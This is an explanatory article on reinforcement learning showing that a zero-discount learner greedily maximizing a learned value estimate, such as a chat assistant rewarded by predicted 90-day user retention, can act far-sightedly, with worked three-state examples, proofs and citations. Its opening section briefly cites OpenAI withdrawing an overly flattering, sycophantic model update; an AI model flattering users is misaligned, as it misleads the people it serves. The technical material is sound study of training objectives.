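# Greedy optimization of a learned value estimate and its equivalence to long-horizon reinforcement learning

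## What are a discount factor, a value estimate and a greedy policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. Its designers usually express how much later rewards should count in the program's current choice as a number between 0 and 1, called the discount factor. When the discount factor is near 1, rewards far in the future count almost fully. When it is 0, the program maximizes only the reward that immediately follows each action, and researchers call it myopic. A myopic program may still take the distant future into account if each reward is itself a prediction of what will happen later.

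Suppose a company trains a chat assistant with a predictor that estimates, after each reply, the probability that the user will still be active in 90 days (the user's 90-day retention). That estimate is the reward for the reply. The company sets the discount factor to zero, so training pushes each reply toward a higher estimate and ignores the estimates that later replies will earn. Although the training objective stops at the end of each reply, a reply scores well only if it raises the estimated probability that the user will be active three months later. An assistant that reliably produces such replies may look, from the outside, as if it is planning three months ahead.

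Real systems come close to this. OpenAI describes training its chat models in the same way, one reply at a time. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's notice about an overly flattering update it withdrew, includes a plan to revise its feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded replies by the predicted chance of a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They chose that signal partly because it correlated with retention. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day came with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They did not predict retention directly, and they warned that very long-term signals like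 this can be much harder to model.

The closest match is Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model that makes 39 predictions about the user at every turn, including whether the user will return within a given number of days. They scored each candidate reply by a weighted sum of such predictions and trained the chatbot to prefer high-scoring replies. In a live comparison, the new version improved long-term retention. But retention was only one part of the score. Scoring replies by predicted return alone produced less than half the gain in simulated conversations, because the predictions barely differed between candidate replies. Outside chat, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards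 Learning* (2026) defines a similar target for a recommender system, with a reward of 1 if the user comes back within a set time window and 0 otherwise, and uses predicted later behaviour as a proxy for that outcome.

### Returns, values and greedy choice

To say whether such systems are short-sighted, one needs a few definitions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives them in their standard form.

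A state, s, is the situation in which the learner chooses, and an action, a, is what it chooses. In a conversation, it is natural to treat the whole exchange so far as the state and one complete reply as the action. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup to study negotiating chat agents, with the other party's answer producing the next state. The reward, r(s, a), is the number the learner receives for taking action a in state s. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of several actions, for each state.

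The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of the discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The return is the present reward plus γ times the next reward, γ² times the one after that, and so on. Jiang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 per turn, so the reward for a deal struck on the fifth turn of a negotiation is multiplied by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at each step, so an interaction with γ = 0.9 lasts about ten steps on average. With γ = 0, the return is just the immediate reward, r₀.

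Returns depend on luck and on what the learner does later, so the theory works with averages under a named policy. The state value is

V^π(s) = the expected return from state s when the learner follows π.

It measures how good it is to be somewhere, given how one will behave from there on. The action value is

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over the possible next states. This is the expected return from taking action a once, whatever π would have done, and following π afterwards. The difference between the two is the advantage:

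Adv^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

The advantage of an action in a given state measures how much better the action is than what the policy would get on average from that state. A positive advantage means the policy would improve if it chose the action more often in that state.

Among all policies at least one is best in every state (for problems with finitely many states and actions), and V* and Q* denote its values. They satisfy

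V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a),

which means that the value of a state under the best policy is the value of the best action there. Together with the formula for Q, this lets one compute values backwards from the end of a problem, without listing every possible future.

A greedy policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest immediate score:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes score(s, a).

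A greedy policy need not be short-sighted, because the score it maximizes can measure long-term reward. A policy that is greedy with respect to the raw reward r maximizes only the immediate reward, while one that is greedy with respect to Q* is optimal over the whole future. When there are few possible actions, a program can compare them all. A message has too many possible replies for that, so Zhu and colleagues approximated the greedy choice by sampling a limited number of candidates and keeping the one with the highest score.

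A value estimate is a learned function that predicts return, used here as the immediate reward. A value estimate fitted to logged long-term outcomes is also called an outcome predictor. The 90-day retention model in the puzzle is an example. It counts a user who is active on day 90 as a return of 1 and an absent user as a return of 0, so the expected return is the probability that the user is active on day 90.

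### The problem a zero-discount learner solves

A zero-discount learner is trained to maximize only the immediate reward of each action. Its task is called a contextual bandit ("bandit" after the slot machine). The learner sees a situation, picks an action, collects a reward, and then faces a new situation that its action did not influence. Murphy's example is an advertising system that chooses an ad to suit the web page a visitor is reading. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020), a theoretical paper on how much data each kind of problem requires, treats a contextual bandit as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one step. According to the paper, the bandit lacks two difficulties of reinforcement learning, the long planning horizon and the unknown way in which actions lead from state to state. Without these difficulties, the learner only needs to choose the action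 with the highest immediate reward.

A zero-discount learner can still act in an environment where its actions affect later states. A chat assistant's reply, for example, affects what the user writes next, and so the assistant's next state, but the training objective gives the reply no credit for that effect. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) describe such a case in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. At a discount of zero, their learner solves a bandit problem whose states come from running its own policy in the original many-step environment. They add that optimizing the choice in the starting states alone is not enough, because the learner will also meet other states.

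### A three-state example

A simple example has three states (A, B and C), a discount factor of 0.9, and no randomness. The learner starts in A.

- In A, "cash" pays 2 and ends the problem. "Invest" pays 0 and leads to B.
- In B, "cash" pays 1 and ends the problem, "wait" pays 0 and stays in B, and "invest" pays 0 and leads to C.
- In C, the only action pays 10 and ends the problem.

We can find the optimal values by working backwards from state C, where V*(C) = 10. In B, investing gives no immediate reward but leads to C one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Cashing is worth only 1, so V*(B) = 9. Waiting in B leaves the learner in the same state one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In A, investing leads to B and is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while cashing is worth 2, so V*(A) = 8.1.

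| State | Action | Immediate reward | Q* (γ = 0.9) | Advantage under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash | 2 | 2 | −6.1 |
| A | invest | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| B | cash | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| B | wait | 0 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| B | invest | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C | collect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A zero-discount learner trained on the raw reward uses only the third column. In A it compares 2 with 0 and cashes, for a return of 2 when 8.1 was available. More data or a larger network would not help, because cashing is already the optimal choice at a discount factor of zero. The learner also never reaches B, so it gathers no experience of what lies beyond. If it started in B, it would cash there too, for a return of 1.

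Murphy has a similar example, a short corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping onto the goal at one end. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so everywhere else the learner has no reason to prefer either direction. The three-state problem is worse, because the immediate reward in A favors the wrong action. At γ = 1, every move in the corridor has the same value, because the learner can still reach the goal whatever it does, so the learner can't use the values to choose a direction. Similarly, at γ = 1 the action "wait" in state B would be worth 10, the same as investing, and a greedy policy that broke the tie badly could wait forever and collect nothing. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 less than investing, so there is no tie.

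### The learner's discount and the estimate's discount

Suppose the Q* column replaces the raw reward and the learner's discount stays at zero. In A the learner compares 2 with 8.1 and invests; in B it compares 1, 8.1 and 9 and invests again. The learner is as myopic as before, but it follows the best policy because the reward now includes a second discount factor, the 0.9 used to compute Q*.

The learner's discount factor determines how much rewards from later steps count in the training objective, and the estimate's discount factor determines how much later outcomes count in the prediction that serves as the reward. An engineer can set the two independently, so a statement such as "this system was trained with γ = 0" does not specify the estimate's discount factor.

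Cheng and colleagues built a method that can shift the weight on the future from the learner's discount to its reward. They start with a problem with discount γ and a guess h at the optimal state values. For a mixing number λ between 0 and 1, the learner receives the reward r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] and uses the discount λγ. Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem. When λ = 0, the learner's discount is zero and γ appears only in the reward, where it multiplies E[h(s′)]. If the guess is perfect, so that h = V*, the value of investing in A is as follows.

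| λ | Learner's discount | Reward for "invest" in A | Added by looking ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

The total is 8.1 in each row, and investing beats cashing by the same margin. If the guess h were imperfect, the rows would differ, and the outcome would depend more on the quality of h at lower values of λ.

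The discount factor used to compute the value estimate affects what a learner does even when the learner's own discount factor is zero. If the action values in the same problem are computed with 0.4 instead of 0.9, investing in A is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6, less than the 2 for cashing. A zero-discount learner rewarded with these values cashes at once, whereas with the 0.9 values it invests.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments show the same contrast. Their baseline, which they label γ = 0, trains on each turn as an independent decision. Their method also optimizes one reply at a time with the same single-turn algorithm, but its reward is a learned Q with a discount of 0.9. The learner's discount is therefore the same in both systems.

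In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind proposal for making reinforcement learning safer by shortening its horizon, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) state that optimizing only the next reward is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero or a horizon of one step. They add that an agent trained this way can still learn non-myopic behaviour if that reward carries information about anticipated future rewards.

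The retention-trained assistant therefore has a learner's discount of zero and an estimate that reaches 90 days ahead. A fixed window differs from a discount factor because it counts activity on day 90 in full and ignores activity on day 91, whereas discounting would gradually reduce the weight of each later day. But the window serves the same purpose as the 0.9 in Q*, since it determines which consequences of a reply can affect its reward. The assistant's training objective is short-sighted, but whether its behavior is too depends on what the predictor has learned about those 90 days.

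## Why does a greedy policy on a value estimate act far-sightedly?

In the three-state example, a zero-discount learner rewarded with the optimal action values, Q*, invests in A and again in B, just as a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would. More generally, in any problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q* earns as much over the long run as any policy can. The guarantee is weaker for Q^π, the action values of the policy π already in use, which a company can estimate from its own logs. Acting greedily on Q^π gives a policy at least as good as π, but after one round it may still be partly short-sighted.

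### Greedy choice on the optimal action values

The optimal action values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)].

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the average value of the best action in the next state. The value of that next action is defined the same way, so it includes the next reward and the value of the best action after it. Because this repeats at every step, the value of the present action already accounts for all later rewards.

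To prove that greedy choice on these numbers is optimal, let g be a policy that takes the action with the highest Q* in each state. The value of that action is V*(s), so

V*(s) = r(s, g(s)) + γ E[V*(s₁)],

where s₁ is the next state. The same equation holds in s₁, whichever state that turns out to be, because g is greedy there too. Substituting it again and again gives, after n steps,

V*(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿ E[V*(sₙ)].

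The first part is the reward g collects in n steps, and the second is the value it has yet to collect. Since V* cannot exceed a fixed number and γⁿ shrinks toward zero, the second part vanishes as n grows. This leaves V*(s) = V^g(s), so g earns the best possible return from every state. From A in the example, the substitution gives 8.1 = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10. At each step, g compares only the scores of the actions available then.

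Conversely, a policy that sometimes takes an action with less than the highest Q* in some state is not optimal, because its value there is an average that includes a number below the maximum, V*. The best long-horizon policies are therefore exactly the greedy ones. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, states this as an "if and only if", and Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, takes it as the definition of an optimal policy. Remembering how it reached the current state would not let a policy do better, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

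A designer who has V* but not Q* can get the same behaviour from one-step lookahead, which scores each action by r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]. This equals Q*(s, a), so both methods choose the same actions. But unlike Q*, which scores a reply directly, lookahead requires a model of what follows each action. For a chat assistant, that means predicting the user's next message.

Lookahead must also include the immediate reward. If cashing in at A gave a reward of 9 instead of 2, cashing in would be the best action there. But a learner scored only on the discounted value of the next state would still invest, because it would compare 0 for cashing in with 8.1 for investing.

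Greedy choice depends only on how the scores rank the actions within a state. Replacing Q* with advantages changes the values in state A from 2 and 8.1 to −6.1 and 0, and the learner still invests. Any other change that preserves the order of actions within each state also leaves the greedy choice the same, even if the change differs from state to state. A retention predictor could overstate every user's chance of staying by 20 percentage points and still produce the best policy if it ranked the candidate replies correctly.

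The sizes of the gaps matter once the policy is not strictly greedy. Some training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly. Xu proves that this makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward, but also makes it more random. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the best zero-discount policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Rewarded with Q*, it would invest in B about 71% of the time and wait about 29%, and its return from A would be about 7.8 instead of 8.1. Multiplying all the scores by ten would preserve their ranking but cut waiting to about one time in 8,000.

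### What the proof requires

The proof needs the uncollected value to shrink to zero, which happens if γ is below 1 or if the interaction is certain to end. At γ = 1, the uncollected value for the greedy policy that always waits in B is still 10 after any number of steps. *Dynamic Programming*, a textbook chapter on computing policies from a known model of the environment, gives the same condition for a policy's values to exist and be unique.

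The policy must also be greedy in every state it reaches. Investing in state A is worth 8.1 only if the learner invests again in state B. If it cashes in state B instead, it gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, less than half of what it would have earned by cashing in state A. States that the policy never reaches do not affect its return, so a learner that starts in state B can have any rule for state A.

Real training only approximates this condition. In the idealized version of their method, Jiang and colleagues assume an optimizer that finds the best reply in every state separately. In practice they use GRPO, which samples several replies, compares their scores and makes the better ones more likely. These updates adjust a single network and are averaged over the sampled states, so a state that is rarely sampled has little influence on the result, even if a mistake there would be serious.

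Finally, the learner has to see the state that the scores depend on. Suppose a customer is equally likely to want a refund or a repair, and the assistant cannot tell which. The right answer gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and either ends the conversation. Small talk gives 0 and reveals nothing. A predictor that sees the customer's file scores the right answer at 1 and small talk at 0.9, because the right answer would still be available one turn later, discounted by 0.9. The assistant does not see the file, so it can only compare average scores, which are 0.5 for each answer and 0.9 for small talk. A greedy assistant would make small talk forever and get no reward, although guessing would give 0.5 on average.

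The scores in this example are correct for an assistant that knows what the customer wants. Belomestny and colleagues treat problems with hidden states separately, as partially observable problems. One remedy is to define the state as everything the learner has seen and to compute the values for a learner with only that information. Jiang and colleagues define the state this way, as the conversation so far.

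### Greedy choice on the current policy's action values

Q* is the value of taking an action and then following the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. A company's logs record what happened after its deployed assistant replied, so a predictor fitted to them estimates Q^π, where π is that assistant's policy. Q^π is the value of an action if the learner returns to π afterward. But a learner trained on these scores will make new choices in later states too, so the scores are based on a policy it will no longer follow.

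The policy improvement theorem says that, with exact scores, this discrepancy can only help. Let π′ be a new policy that scores at least as well as π on π's own action values, in every state:

E[Q^π(s, a)] ≥ V^π(s), with a chosen by π′, for every s.

Then

V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) for every s.

The second inequality is strict wherever the first is. The greedy policy always meets the condition, because the highest action value in a state is at least as large as the average under π. A policy that only makes better actions more likely also meets it, as long as its average action value does not fall below the average under π in any state. Jiang and colleagues rely on this version to justify training a language model one reply at a time.

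The proof replaces π by π′ one step at a time. Imagine a learner that follows π′ for the first action and π from then on. By the assumption, its expected return is at least V^π(s):

V^π(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γV^π(s₁)].

The term V^π(s₁) is the return from following π in the next state. The assumption holds there as well, so using π′ for one more action cannot lower the return:

V^π(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^π(s₂)].

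A third step gives

V^π(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V^π(s₃)],

and so on. Each line is the return of a learner that switches back to π one step later than the learner in the line before. As the switch moves further away, its effect on the return shrinks to nothing, and the right-hand side becomes V^π′(s).

*Policy Iteration* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a short version of the same argument. Raising the value of the states that follow an action cannot lower the value of the action. So if one step of π′ followed by π is at least as good as π, then two steps of π′ followed by π are at least as good as one, and so on indefinitely.

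One round of greedy training on Q^π is one such improvement. In policy iteration, the designer then fits a new estimate to the new policy, trains greedily on that, and repeats. With exact values, this procedure cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. If a round improves no state, then V^π(s) equals the highest Q^π(s, a) in every state. This is Bellman's optimality equation, and V* is its only solution, so π was already optimal.

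The procedure also reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. Until then, each round produces a policy that is strictly better in at least one state and worse in none, so no policy repeats. A finite problem has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state (six in the three-state example), so the rounds must end. Errors in the value estimate weaken this guarantee.

Policy iteration often needs only a few rounds. *Dynamic Programming* describes a car-rental firm with two locations, up to 20 cars at each, and a discount factor of 0.9 per day. A rental earns $10, and moving a car overnight costs $2. Starting from a policy that never moves a car, policy iteration reaches the best policy after four rounds, although there are 441 states. Van Roy's example is a queue of up to 20 customers with a slow and a fast mode of service. Starting from a policy that always uses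 the slow mode, policy iteration takes six rounds to reach the best policy, which switches to the fast mode once the queue reaches 13.

### Two rounds in the three-state example

Suppose the current policy in the three-state problem is "always cash". It gets 2 from A, 1 from B and 10 from C, where collecting is the only option. In A, investing leads to B, where this policy cashes for 1, so investing scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In B, investing leads to C and scores 0.9 × 10 = 9.

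| State | Action | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash | 2 | 2 |
| A | invest | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | cash | 1 | 1 |
| B | wait | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | invest | 9 | 9 |
| C | collect | 10 | 10 |

In round 1, the greedy learner switches to investing in B but still cashes in A, because the estimate for A is 2 for cashing and 0.9 for investing. Its return from A is therefore still 2. Training longer on the same estimate would not change that, because the learner already picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. The estimate for investing in A is based on cashing in B, which the learner no longer does.

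Refitting corrects the assumption. Under the new policy B is worth 9, so investing in A now scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and in round 2 the learner invests in both states. A third round would change nothing because the round 2 scores already equal Q*, even though they were computed for a policy that still cashes in A. That mistake doesn't affect any score because no action leads back to A.

In a longer problem this can take many rounds. For example, a learner might face a row of ten states in which it can always cash for 2 or invest to move on, with a payment of 10 after the last one. From the first state, investing all the way is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, so it beats cashing. Starting from "always cash", the first round changes only the last of the ten decisions. Investing in any earlier state leads to a state where the current policy cashes, so it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than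 the 2 from cashing immediately. Each further round changes one more decision, working backwards. The learner's return from the first state stays at 2 for nine rounds and rises to 3.5 in the tenth, so someone who watched only that return might give up too early.

The policy behind the estimate determines how far-sighted the learner becomes after a single round. Suppose the three-state learner begins by choosing uniformly at random. Then B is worth about 4.76, because a third of the choices there lead to C. Investing when in A is worth 0.9 × 4.76, or about 4.3, which is more than 2, so one round gives the optimal policy. If the current policy only cashes or invests when in B, investing there about 15% of the time is enough for the first round to change the choice in A. *Dynamic Programming* gives a similar example in a four-by-four grid, where each move earns a reward of −1 until the walker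 reaches an exit. A walker moving at random needs at least 14 moves on average to reach an exit from any other square. A single greedy round on the random policy's values reduces that to between one and three moves, which is optimal.

The same dependence applies to the retention-trained assistant. Suppose that asking about a user's long-term goal pays off only if later replies follow up on it. If the deployed assistant rarely follows up, asking will have little benefit in the logs, and a predictor fitted to them will score the question low. Training may first teach the assistant to follow up on goals that users mention without being asked. Only a predictor fitted to logs collected after that change would score the question higher.

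These calculations also assume that someone can compute the value of every action in every state. Dynamic programming does this from a known model of the environment, but it is harder for a designer who has only logs. If the learner cashes in A, its logs contain no data on investing in B, so even the first round would fail without some exploration. The learner still cashes in A after that round, so the second estimate would again lack data from B. The designer would have to make the learner occasionally invest in A or start some interactions in B. For chat agents, Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model to vary traits such as tone and length at random, so that the logs cover more kinds of reply. The estimate must then correct for the data having come from a different policy.

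### From any score back to a reward

So far the argument has gone from a reward to a score. It also works in the other direction. Take any function M(s, a) that gives each action an immediate score, such as a human rating or the output of a predictor. Then M is the optimal action value for the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of M(s′, a′)].

This reward, R(s, a), is the action's score, M(s, a), minus γ times the expected best score in the next state. Rearranging gives M(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max M(s′, a′)], which is Bellman's equation with M in place of Q*.

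The equation has only one solution. Suppose two functions both satisfied it for the same reward, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state and action. Their immediate rewards are identical, so they can differ only through the next state's maximum, which is multiplied by γ. The difference is therefore at most γD everywhere, so D itself is at most γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero, and the two functions are the same. Mathematicians call this shrinking of differences under Bellman's equation a contraction, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as bringing any two action-value functions strictly closer together.

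A learner that maximizes M with a discount factor of zero therefore has the same best policies as one that maximizes R with a discount factor of γ. The table applies the construction to three scores for the example, with γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Score: Q* | Its reward R | Score: raw reward | Its reward R | Score: round 1 estimate | Its reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
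| A | invest | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −7.2 |
| B | cash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | wait | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −7.2 |
| B | invest | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | collect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For example, suppose the score is the raw reward. Investing in B then scores 0 and leads to C, where the best score is 10, so R = 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9.

With Q* as the score, the construction returns the original rewards. Using the raw reward instead produces a problem where every move toward a better state is penalized by the discounted value of getting there. A long-horizon learner in that problem gains nothing by investing, so it cashes in A just as the myopic learner does. The round 1 estimate corresponds to a problem where entering B from A, or staying in B, carries a penalty of 7.2. Cashing in A and investing in B is the best long-term plan for that problem, though not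 for the original one.

*From r to Q\** (2024) proves a related result for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token leads to exactly one longer text, and the text eventually ends. In that setting, every reward function has its own optimal action values, Q*. The reward for a token is its Q* minus V*, the optimal value of the resulting text. The proof works backwards from the end of the text, so it needs no discount factor below 1.

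The construction also covers scores that were not derived from a return. The retention predictor's 90-day window moves forward with the conversation, so replies on Monday and Tuesday are scored over windows that end on different days. No single return with a fixed deadline matches those scores, but the formula still gives a reward for which they are optimal action values.

The result is so general that even a table of random numbers is the optimal action value of some reward, so the existence of R does not show that M reflects a sensible long-term goal. R may also have to depend on more than outcomes. If B had two ways to cash that both ended the problem, M could be higher for one than the other, but a reward based only on the state reached would be the same for both.

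### What the equivalence covers

A zero-discount learner with reward Q* and a long-horizon learner with reward r have the same optimal policies, including ties, provided the zero-discount learner maximizes its reward in every state. This equivalence does not extend to suboptimal policies. Suppose one learner invests in state A and then cashes out in state B, while another cashes out in A immediately. The first collects Q* scores of 8.1 and 1, an average of 4.55 per action, and the second collects a single score of 2. The first has the higher average score, but its actual return is 0.9, compared with 2 for the second.

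Language models trained over long horizons can also be far from the shared optimum. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must cross ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The study computed the exact Q* of every move, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a limited number of moves left. In identical states, it then compared a base model with one trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning.

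The trained model did much better over whole games, but its individual moves were not consistently better and were sometimes worse. Its advantage was clearest after mistakes and late in the game. An optimal policy would always choose a move with the highest Q*. A zero-discount learner rewarded with Q* would receive a lower reward for each inferior move, but the study did not include one, so we don't know which method would have played better.

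The two learners can also arrive at the same policy in different ways. In the three-state problem, a zero-discount learner rewarded with Q* receives 8.1 the first time it invests in state A, even if it has never seen C. A long-horizon learner that starts without an estimate receives 0 for the same action, and it must reach C and propagate the value of the reward of 10 back through B before it prefers investing.

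Fitting Q* still required either the data from C or a model of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that methods for solving the same equation can need very different amounts of computation and data. With a known model, dynamic programming shrinks its error by a constant factor in each sweep over the states. For reinforcement learning from sampled experience, the guaranteed rate of convergence is slower and holds only with enough exploration.

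The equivalence also does not determine how a trained system chooses its actions. A table with the entries "invest, invest, collect" and a program that searches ahead through B and C before each move are both optimal for both learners. Both earn 8.1 from A, so neither the return nor the Q* scores distinguish them.

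## How does the long horizon get into the estimate?

An engineer fits a value estimate to examples, each of which pairs a state and an action with a target number called the label. The estimate can account for rewards only as far into the future as the label does. There are two standard ways to make labels. Monte Carlo regression uses the return that followed the action, which is known only when the interaction ends. Temporal-difference learning uses the reward from one step plus the estimate's own value for the next state, which stands in for all later rewards.

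### Waiting for the return

Suppose the log contains one run through the three-state problem, in which the learner invested in A, invested in B and collected 10 in C. Monte Carlo regression adds up the discounted rewards from each action to the end of the run. The label is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for A, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for B and 10 for C. Each update then moves the estimate toward its label:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

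Here G is the return, and the step size α is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. With α = 1 and all values starting at zero, a single pass gives 8.1, 9 and 10. These equal the optimal values only because the run followed the best policy. If the learner had invested in A and then cashed in B, the label for A would have been 0.9.

When the environment is random, the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. The function that minimizes average squared error then assigns each state-action pair the mean of the returns that followed it. With enough data, that mean is Q^π for the logged policy. The regression does not have to model time, so Jiang and colleagues label every reply in a negotiation with the discounted return from the rest of the conversation, then fit a model to those labels as they would to human ratings. They estimate Q^π rather than Q* because each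 label for Q* would require a search for the best possible reply at the next turn. Repeating that search on one log could also push the policy toward replies that the log does not cover.

The 90-day retention predictor is a Monte Carlo estimate too, since its label is what actually happened on day 90.

### Learning from the next prediction

On average, the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, builds temporal-difference learning on this condition. The amount by which one observed step violates it is the temporal-difference error:

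δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The update is V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, which moves V(s) toward the target r + γV(s′). After the last action there is no next state, so V(s′) counts as zero. Training an estimate on a target that contains its own value for the next state is called bootstrapping. The estimate can improve even when V(s′) is wrong, because the target also includes a real reward that the old prediction lacked.

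The table shows the same run with updates made in the order of the visits, again with α = 1 and values starting at zero.

| Pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Where the error is not zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | C (10) |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | B (9) |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | A (8.1) |

In the first pass, only C changes, because the updates for A and B use next-state values that are still zero. The value reaches B in the second pass and A in the third. With α = 0.5, the lag is worse, and after three passes A's estimate is only 1.0 under temporal-difference learning, compared with 7.1 under Monte Carlo regression.

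Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, points out that updating backwards through the sequence removes the delay. Updating C, then B, then A gives all three values in one pass. This requires a finished run, so it works for a company training on stored logs but not for a program that learns while it acts.

The same rule can be used to learn action values. If the target uses the next action in the log, the estimate approaches Q^π, and if it uses the next action with the highest estimated value, the estimate approaches Q*. On this path the numbers are the same as in the table, so after two passes the estimate for investing in A would be 0. A zero-discount learner rewarded with that estimate would take the reward of 2, because too little training shortens the estimate's horizon even when its discount factor is right.

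### The critic of 1983

Sutton traces temporal-difference learning to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, before the method had that name. The program adjusted its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes the design closest to a zero-discount learner with a learned reward. That design balanced a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, possibly long after the push that caused the failure.

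The pole-balancing program had two parts. One, now called the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure and used its predictions to evaluate each push as it happened. A push that moved the pole from a dangerous position to a safer one could earn a good score immediately, even though no failure had yet occurred or been avoided. Barto, Sutton and Watkins describe this in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* as turning the failure signal into a moment-to-moment evaluation.

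In Barto's later version of the design, the actor's reward is the temporal-difference error. He argues that the actor needs only a "tactical" objective, which counts immediate reward, and not a "strategic" one, which counts long-run reward, because the critic has already included the long run in the signal. In state A of the three-state problem, a critic with the optimal values would score investing at 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 and cashing at 2 − 8.1 = −6.1, which are the two actions' advantages under the best policy.

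Unlike the retention-trained assistant's predictor, which stays fixed while the assistant trains, the critic in the actor-critic design learns alongside the policy and has to keep up with its changes. Early in training, the critic's signal gives credit only to the last action before a reward, as in the first row of the table.

### What bootstrapping gains and risks

A return depends on everything that happens after an action, including a lot of luck. Sutton describes a board game in which a player knows from long experience that one position loses 90% of the time. One day the player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. Monte Carlo regression labels the unfamiliar position 1, a sure win. Temporal-difference learning labels it 0.1, the known value of the bad position, which is much closer to the truth.

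If the unfamiliar position always leads to the bad one, a label based on a single game is typically off by 0.3 (the standard deviation of an outcome that is 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise). If the player's estimate for the bad position is based on 100 games, it is typically off by only 0.03. Bootstrapping uses that estimate as the label for the unfamiliar position, which therefore benefits from those 100 games after one visit.

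Sutton tested this on a random walk along five states, with an exit at each end. The task was to predict the probability of leaving on the right. He trained on 100 separate sets of ten walks, repeating each set until the predictions stopped changing. Pure temporal-difference learning had the lowest error, and the supervised method, which learned from final outcomes, had the highest. The supervised method fits the outcomes in the training data best, but that includes their random variation. Temporal-difference learning converges to the values implied by how often one state followed another in the data. When Sutton presented each set only once, a mixture of the two did best, because pure temporal-difference learning was slow to pass values back to earlier states.

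Bootstrapping introduces bias. If the next state's estimated value is wrong, the label is wrong in the same direction every time, and more data of the same kind won't average out the error. Suppose that in Sutton's game the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the unfamiliar one. The correct value for the unfamiliar position is then 1, but bootstrapping would still pull its estimate toward the bad position's average. This happens because the state description leaves out something that affects the result.

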